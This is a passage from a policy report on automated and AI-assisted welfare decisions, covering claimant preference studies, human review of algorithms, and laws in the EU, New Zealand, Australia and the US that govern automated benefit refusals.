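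The conjoint experiment does not support the explanation that claimants are more reluctant because they would suffer from the false rejections. Raising false rejections by half made non-claimants 64 percentage points less likely to choose a program, and claimants 58 points less likely. Halving the wait made non-claimants 19 points more likely to choose a program, and claimants 11 points more likely. Across all the options, claimants gave accuracy 9 per cent less weight than non-claimants did, and speed 51 per cent less.

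Both options in that experiment were AI programs, so it could not measure dislike of AI itself. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise, but did not test what these are. Claimants may want a chance to explain their circumstances, or they may doubt an agency's accuracy figures after scandals such as Robodebt. Distrust would fit the first study's finding that the gap grew to 13 points when the program saved little time and made few extra mistakes. Everyone has a reason to reject a very inaccurate program, but a fairly accurate one appeals mainly to people who believe the figures.

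The low value that claimants placed on speed may also reflect who took part. The British study defined claimants as people receiving Universal Credit, so their own claims had already succeeded. Someone still waiting for a first payment, or wrongly refused one, could have counted as a non-claimant. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so the sample excluded anyone who could not get online or was too ill to participate.

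An average can also hide urgent need. Suppose that 90 of 100 claimants have enough savings to wait and would accept no extra risk of refusal for a faster decision. The other ten face eviction and would accept 20 percentage points of extra risk for each week saved. The average is 2 percentage points, which is more than the 90 would accept and far less than the ten would.

### What non-claimants think claimants want

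Non-claimants in the first American study overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points. The real gap between the groups was 5.9 points, so non-claimants had in effect assumed that claimants were as willing as they were. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

In the UK, Dong and colleagues paid participants 3p for each prediction within 5 points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, so they recognised only about a quarter of the gap. Claimants' predictions were off by 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. Participants could earn at most 60p extra, so a larger reward might have made them try harder. But people who had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon were not detectably better at predicting claimants' answers.

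Dong and colleagues connect this with laboratory findings that people who feel powerful are worse at taking someone else's perspective. They also cite sociological theories that marginalised groups have more reason and opportunity to learn how dominant groups think. They tested neither explanation, and their conjoint experiment shows a smaller difference in insight. In that experiment, non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed by 8.2 points and about accuracy by 4.9 points. Claimants judged non-claimants' interest in speed fairly well but underestimated their concern about accuracy by 8 points.

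These mistakes matter because most officials and voters are not claimants. Even the average from a representative survey mostly reflects the views of non-claimants. In a sample like the first American one, where a fifth of people are claimants, the overall average is 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants'. An agency that wants to know what claimants think has to report their answers separately.

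### The promise of an appeal

Some of the British participants read that claimants could appeal to a public servant if the AI program rejected them. They believed this, but were not significantly more willing to use the program than participants who had not read it. The option to appeal could still have had a small effect, but probably not one as large as the gap between claimants and non-claimants.

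An agency therefore can't assume that a right of appeal will make people accept a less accurate system. Participants may have had good reasons not to treat an appeal as making up for lower accuracy. An appeal takes time and effort, and the description left out how long it would take and how often claimants would win. As in the invented example of refused refugee families, most wrongful refusals can remain in place even when 40 per cent of appeals succeed.

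The result does not measure whether appeals help people who have been refused. Suppose a faster system wrongly refuses 500 more people, half of them appeal and 80 per cent of those appeals succeed. Then 200 people get their benefit, whether or not the right of appeal made anyone more willing to use the system. The other 300 still go without, so the agency also needs to prevent errors.

### A person who makes the final decision

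In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge a system in which a person makes the decision itself, rather than reviewing it on appeal. Their example was software that looks for illegal holiday rentals, based on a system Amsterdam had planned. They interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes, then ran an online experiment with 223 people, who did not need experience of renting out a home.

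Each participant read one of eight scenarios. Either the software decided alone whether to send the owner a warning, or a civil servant evaluated its result and decided. The software used either fixed rules or a calculated probability, and its data came from either public registers or cameras. Participants then rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity from −3 to 3.

Participants gave higher ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity when a civil servant decided, although the researchers had not planned the integrity test in advance. Average benevolence was −0.49 with a civil servant and −1.68 without one, so even with a civil servant, participants did not see much goodwill towards owners in the process. Those who rated ability and integrity higher also tended to find the process fairer.

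Earlier experiments had found little difference between full automation and a person who merely supervised the software. Yurrita and colleagues think their result may differ because their civil servant clearly made the final decision. But participants were judging a written description in which the civil servant evaluated each case. HMRC staff also suspended child benefit manually, but they had little information that could have led them not to suspend it. People who approve of human decisions in principle may not know how little a particular official can do.

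The experiment is also relevant to simplicity because it compared a rule-based system with a probabilistic one. Participants rated the two similarly for integrity, although 20 of the 21 people interviewed judged the system's integrity partly by how it reached its decisions, and many wanted to know which rule an owner had broken. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect of using rules might depend on where the data came from, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.04, with many comparisons).

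The probabilistic scenario listed the factors and marked the more important ones with extra plus signs, so participants could see roughly how the model worked. The experiment therefore did not compare a readable model with a black box. It also did not vary accuracy, and Dong and colleagues did not vary the complexity of their AI programs. To measure how much accuracy claimants would give up for readability, researchers could offer them a points score and a complex learned model with the same error rate and waiting time, and show them the explanation they would receive under each if refused. Researchers could then make the points score gradually less accurate until claimants stopped choosing it.

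### What aid recipients think

No large survey seems to have asked refugees or other aid recipients what they think of automated selection. Ground Truth Solutions' *What crisis affected communities need from a humanitarian reset* draws on more than 34,000 conversations in 12 countries, but they were about what people want from aid in general. Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using AI in 2025* (2025) surveyed aid workers. Ethical Marketing News' *Charities risk losing public trust if AI helps decide who gets support* reports a survey of 3,000 British adults in which 36 per cent felt positive about charities using AI, 27 per cent felt negative and 37 per cent were unsure. Because non-claimants predicted claimants' views so badly, the views of aid workers and the British public can't be used in place of recipients' own.

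The closest evidence comes from a small set of interviews in rural Togo, where the Novissi programme had used phone records to choose whom to pay. The people interviewed in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) wanted phone data used to send cash to the poorest, provided the data and the conclusions drawn from them were accurate. They rejected its use to punish people for not practising religion or to force people to work. Few worried about surveillance itself. They objected mostly to what the data might be used for, which a general question about "AI in aid" would not have measured.

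The participants' condition about accuracy is hard to meet. Ten of the 13 pointed out ways people's actual phone use could lead to wrong conclusions. A woman who shares her brother's phone, for example, may leave few records of her own. Novissi's phone model missed about half of the poorest people. Because the interviews were about helpful uses in principle, they cannot show whether people would accept that many errors.

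### How much weight preferences deserve

People affected by a system have a strong claim to influence it, because they suffer the effects of its mistakes and know things its designers don't. Preferences also affect whether the system works. In the British study, people who were more reluctant to use an AI program also expected to lose more trust in a government that adopted it, and false rejections were more closely linked to lost trust than speed was. Dong and colleagues warn that distrust could stop people from applying at all. But participants answered both questions on the same page, so the link does not show that real errors would reduce trust or applications.

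An agency can also use a survey as an excuse to keep control. Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* argues that consultation is not enough if outsiders still choose the model and decide how much risk is tolerable. It adds that modelling people's preferences can create a false appearance of participation. This could happen with AllotNet if an agency used the system's learned preferences instead of letting recipients question the criteria.

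CDAC Network's *The infrastructure of trust* sets a stricter test, under which participation must be able to affect whether an agency selects, changes, limits or withdraws a system. Amsterdam's Participation Council met part of this test by getting inputs removed from Smart Check, but the pilot went ahead even though the council had called for the project to end.

Majority preferences are a poor guide when errors fall on a minority. Suppose a system saves each of 10,000 claimants a week but wrongly refuses an additional 240 of them, mostly disabled people with unusual records. The average claimant might accept a 2.4 per cent risk if everyone shared it equally, but that does not justify imposing nearly all of it on disabled people. The experiments did not tell participants who would suffer the additional errors.

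The experiments also presented a choice that an agency can often avoid by letting software approve claims but not refuse them. Some claimants would still have to wait, so the agency could ask whether they need an emergency payment while they do. A claimant facing eviction could then say so, and the agency would not have to infer her needs from an average.

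## What laws require of human decision-makers

Few laws distinguish between software that approves claims and software that refuses them. Most either require a person to take part in certain decisions or allow an agency to decide without one. Some of these laws cover only AI, so they may not apply to software that follows rules written by people, however much harm it does. Others cover any automated decision that seriously affects someone, including one based on a simple calculation.

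### The European limit on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit has such an effect, whether the software uses a three-line formula or a neural network.

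A government can still automate such refusals if a law authorises it and protects the claimant's rights. The conditions are stricter for health data, which most disability and sickness claims contain. The agency then needs either a law that serves a substantial public interest or the claimant's explicit consent, which means little if the claimant has no other income.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, since an agency could try to avoid the article by having an official sign every result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score might count as an automated decision if officials nearly always act on it.

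Complexity matters more when the agency has to explain its decisions. In 2025 the same court held that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how an automated decision used their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. An agency can meet this duty more easily with a points score than with Rotterdam's 500 decision trees.

### How the AI Act defines AI

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its results, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. An agency that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary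 competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other results. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. Robodebt's income averaging and Australia's aged care tool would therefore probably fall outside a law like this. A proxy means test is harder to classify, because regression sets the weights but the finished formula is fixed.

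Australia's aged care assessors cannot override their tool. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a European agency will find it hard to ban staff from overriding a learned model, but the Act will not stop it from banning overrides of written rules. An agency might choose written rules to avoid the Act's duties. Catalonia's points score for jobseekers was much less accurate than a random forest, but only the random forest would clearly count as AI under the Act.

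### New Zealand's general power to automate

New Zealand has made it easier to automate welfare decisions. The Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026 lets the Ministry of Social Development approve software to make "any decision" under specified provisions. The ministry's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026) defines an automated decision as one made without substantial human involvement, so the definition covers both simple and complex software. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that the ministry said the changes would not involve generative AI.

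In the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), minister Louise Upston said that the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them straightforward, and that automation would give case managers more time with clients. She promised to automate only decisions that require no discretion. But according to the ministry's statement, further automation needed new legislation partly because the old law contained discretionary powers. The promise therefore seems to depend more on how the ministry uses its power to automate than on what the law allows.

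The ministry must review many benefits at least once a year. If a client confirms that her details are correct, software can continue the payment. If she does not reply, software can suspend it, and the ministry cancels the benefit if she still has not replied after eight weeks, or two years for pensioners. She normally gets 20 working days' notice. As in Britain's child benefit checks, someone who does not reply may still be eligible.

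The government expects the wider automation package to save NZ$158 million over five years. Only about NZ$20.5 million of this comes from the 2026 Act, all of it from a new rule that removes a child from a carer's benefit at 18 unless the carer shows that the child is still in education and not financially independent. Carers did not have to confirm this before, so some of the savings may come from families who are still entitled to the money but fail to reply.

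The opposition Green Party (2026) objected that a computer cannot tell whether the rules fit a family's situation. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported stronger safeguards but remained concerned about such a general power. One safeguard requires substantial human involvement if the ministry cannot remove or sufficiently reduce unintended bias in an automated process. This assumes that staff will be less biased than the software, but Amsterdam's tests of its own caseworkers give reason to doubt that.

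Parliament passed the bill under urgency on 29 May, without public submissions or committee hearings, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*. It received royal assent on 4 June, as the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) records, and was due to take effect on 1 July.

### Automated judgement in Australia's disability scheme

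Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). On 19 August, Parliament passed a law that is mainly intended to slow the growth of the scheme's costs but also lets computers make "evaluative determinations" (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026). These determinations involve discretion, an evaluative judgement or a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim is valid.

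The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes a procedure much narrower than this definition suggests. The agency's chief executive must write a decision tree that lists circumstances and the outcome each always leads to. A computer must be able to establish objectively whether the circumstances exist, and any case outside the list goes to a person. For example, software might approve a claim for equipment if the item is cheap, on an approved list and consistent with the participant's plan.

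Unlike the GDPR or New Zealand's Act, this law in effect requires a simple model for evaluative determinations, because the chief executive could hardly specify in advance what a large learned model would output in every case.

The government justifies automation by the volume of claims. The agency processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day, many already with the help of computers. Even at one minute each, checking them by hand would take 11,000 hours a day, or nearly 1,500 full-time staff. The law explicitly authorizes this practice. The authorization initially covers payments and the grouping of supports, but the minister can add other provisions unless Parliament objects.

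The chief executive can replace an automated result that is wrong and backdate the correction. People keep their existing rights of review. Notices that the law already requires must tell people that a computer made the decision, and the agency must report each year on the kinds of automated results it found to be wrong. However, if the chief executive fails to take reasonable steps to make sure an automated decision is lawful, that failure does not make the decision invalid. The department says that without this rule thousands of daily payments would be uncertain, and that courts can still review decisions.

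In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission on the original bill, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) wrote that they knew of no precedent in Australian law for automating discretion. They also objected that only the chief executive can replace an automated result, and that the chief executive cannot delegate this power and has no duty to consider requests to use it. If one claim in 10,000 led to a request, the chief executive would receive 66 a day.

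Automating a rule can block a legal exception even if the rule is objective. The department expects software to reject payments that would exceed the limit in a participant's plan. The law allows extra funding if the participant has been a victim of fraud, and a person would probably make that decision. But unless the software detects possible fraud or someone reviews the rejection, staff might not consider the exception until the participant complains. Australian jobseekers lost payments through a similar fault in the Targeted Compliance Framework.

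The government amended the bill before it passed. The agency must publish details of certain automated procedures seven days before they start, and an independent review of the changes will follow in 2029 (Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). A disability organisation could read a decision tree in seven days, but would hardly have time to test it on its members' cases. Later amendments require the agency to explain a debt and give participants 28 days to respond before deciding whether to recover the money (Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)*, 2026). After the law passed, the Australian Council of Social Service still warned that it could recreate the conditions behind Robodebt, abilityNEWS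 reported.

These safeguards generally do not apply when software only recommends a result to an official. That exemption could matter more than the decision trees. Brennan and colleagues describe plans for a tool that would generate participants' support budgets after an interview. Staff could ask for a new assessment but not change the budget. An agency spokesperson said the tool was not an automated system because trained assessors would do the assessments.

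### Which systems each law covers

By 2024, Australian legislation contained 46 provisions that let computers make decisions, with no consistent safeguards. The government has asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a common framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The framework is meant to cover automated decisions in general, so it could include those made using simple written rules.

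The US government regulates its agencies' use of AI through Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, but does not exempt learned models for being simple.

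Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, including human oversight and written assessments of each system's purpose, data and likely effects. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that inspectors examined five high-impact systems at the US tax authority and found that two had no documented assessment and four had no records of data quality tests. The tax authority promised to complete the assessments by November 2026.

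The table applies each law or policy to two imaginary systems. One averages people's income and sends debt letters with no official involved. The other is a machine-learning model that gives each claim a fraud score, which an official considers before acting. The entries are inferred from the scope of each law, not from court rulings.

| Law or policy | Automated income averaging | Fraud score that an official considers |
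|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered | Covered only if the official draws strongly on the score |
| EU AI Act | Probably not covered | Covered as high-risk |
| New Zealand's 2026 Act | Covered | Not covered if the official's involvement is substantial |
| Australia's disability law | Needs legal authority | Generally needs no special authority |
| US M-25-21 | Not covered | Covered if the score is a principal basis for the decision |

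A law on automated decisions may not cover an influential score if an official is involved in the decision, and a law on AI may not cover a harmful formula if people wrote it. Europe has both kinds of law, so each can cover some of the cases the other leaves out.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. He found that 20 restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

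Green argues that nearly all of these policies ask people to do something they cannot do reliably. An agency can satisfy the first kind of rule with an official who approves everything. A right to human review after the decision puts the burden on someone who has already been harmed. Discretion can also make outcomes worse, and Green, like De-Arteaga and colleagues, cites evidence of racial bias in how American judges use risk scores. The policies that require meaningful involvement do not define it, but they suggest that reviewers should understand the system, weigh all the relevant information and be free to disagree.

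His second objection is that a human reviewer can make a bad system seem acceptable. Wisconsin's supreme court acknowledged that the COMPAS risk score was imperfect but allowed its use in sentencing because judges kept their discretion. If the score leads to an unjust sentence, the vendor and the officials who bought it can blame the judge.

Green's first objection does not hold for every kind of benefit decision. He acknowledges that Allegheny County's hotline workers corrected many faulty scores, and the later Colorado trial found benefits when teams had other information and time to discuss it. His second objection applies even if people sometimes review well. HMRC, for example, could truthfully say that staff had manually made even its wrongful child benefit suspensions.

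Under Green's alternative, an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification and evidence, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

A benefits agency could test human oversight by giving caseworkers 200 old files with the software's recommendations, including 40 recommendations that the agency knows are wrong. At 30 minutes per file, this would take only 100 hours. If the caseworkers corrected only ten of the wrong recommendations, the agency could not use their review as a reason to adopt the software. The agency would also need to count how many correct recommendations they changed.

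Amsterdam came close to this approach by testing Smart Check and consulting benefit recipients, but the recipients could not veto the pilot. Waiting for public approval could also cause harmful delays after a disaster, unless an aid agency obtained it in advance. If only new algorithms had to pass the test, an agency could keep a worse human process that it had never been asked to justify.

### A human decision as a right

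Some people value human decisions for reasons other than accuracy, which Green's evidence on errors does not fully address. Green cites Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement in decisions that involve ethics and context. A person can recognise a circumstance that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. Davy, in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, adds that officials can use an algorithm to distance themselves from a decision, so that nobody has to answer for it. On this view, a claimant should be heard by someone who could change their mind, even if software would be right more often.

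This argument does not justify token review, because an official who cannot change the result, or has only 20 seconds to consider it, gives the claimant neither individual judgement nor a person who is really responsible for the decision. Green and those who defend human decision-making can therefore agree that many existing arrangements are inadequate.

They must diverge when a capable official makes more mistakes than the software. If officials wrongly refuse 40 of every 1,000 eligible people and the software only 30, a right to a human decision means that ten more people are wrongly refused. It is hard to argue that those ten are better off because a person considered their case. Green himself concedes, citing Aziz Huq's work, that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable.

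### When only a person may refuse

Part of this conflict can be avoided with a one-sided rule that lets software approve claims but requires it to send every apparent refusal to a person. The reviewer can turn a refusal into an approval but never the reverse, so even a careless reviewer cannot wrongly refuse more people than the software alone would have, although a refusal may take longer.

Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do that. The ban covers any algorithm or software tool, so it applies even to a simple formula.

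For welfare, Brennan and colleagues proposed that Australia generally ban the automation of discretion, except where automation clearly benefits the person affected. Parliament did not adopt this rule. In New Zealand, the ministry told RNZ (2025) that it did not use automated decisions for sanctions or failures to meet obligations, and did not plan to. That policy covers only some adverse decisions, since software can suspend a benefit when a client does not reply.

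The number of staff needed for human review depends mainly on how many claims the software cannot approve. In Australia's disability scheme, if software rejected 1 per cent of 660,000 daily claims and a person spent five minutes on each rejection, the reviews would take 550 hours a day, or about 73 full-time staff. Spending one minute on every claim would take nearly 1,500 staff. Some of the 73 would mostly confirm that a plan had run out of money, but they could also notice signs of fraud against the participant.

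Wrongful approvals are another problem, and fraudsters can learn what the software approves. The agency would need to check a random sample of approvals and avoid demanding large repayments from people who made honest mistakes.

A rule that requires human involvement only for refusals is harder to apply when the decision is about an amount. If a man asks for A$500 of equipment and software approves A$300, the agency has refused him A$200. Similarly, assigning an older person to level 3 of 8 grants that level and refuses the higher ones. The rule would protect these people only if it counted any award below what they had asked for or previously received as a refusal.

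An agency can also refuse a request by not answering it. Under Australia's new disability law, a request for an unscheduled plan reassessment counts as refused if the agency does not answer within 90 days. The participant can then seek a review, but the request can be refused without any official having read it. A ban on automated refusals would have to cover such deadlines too. Otherwise, an understaffed agency could comply with the ban by leaving difficult requests unread until the deadline passes.
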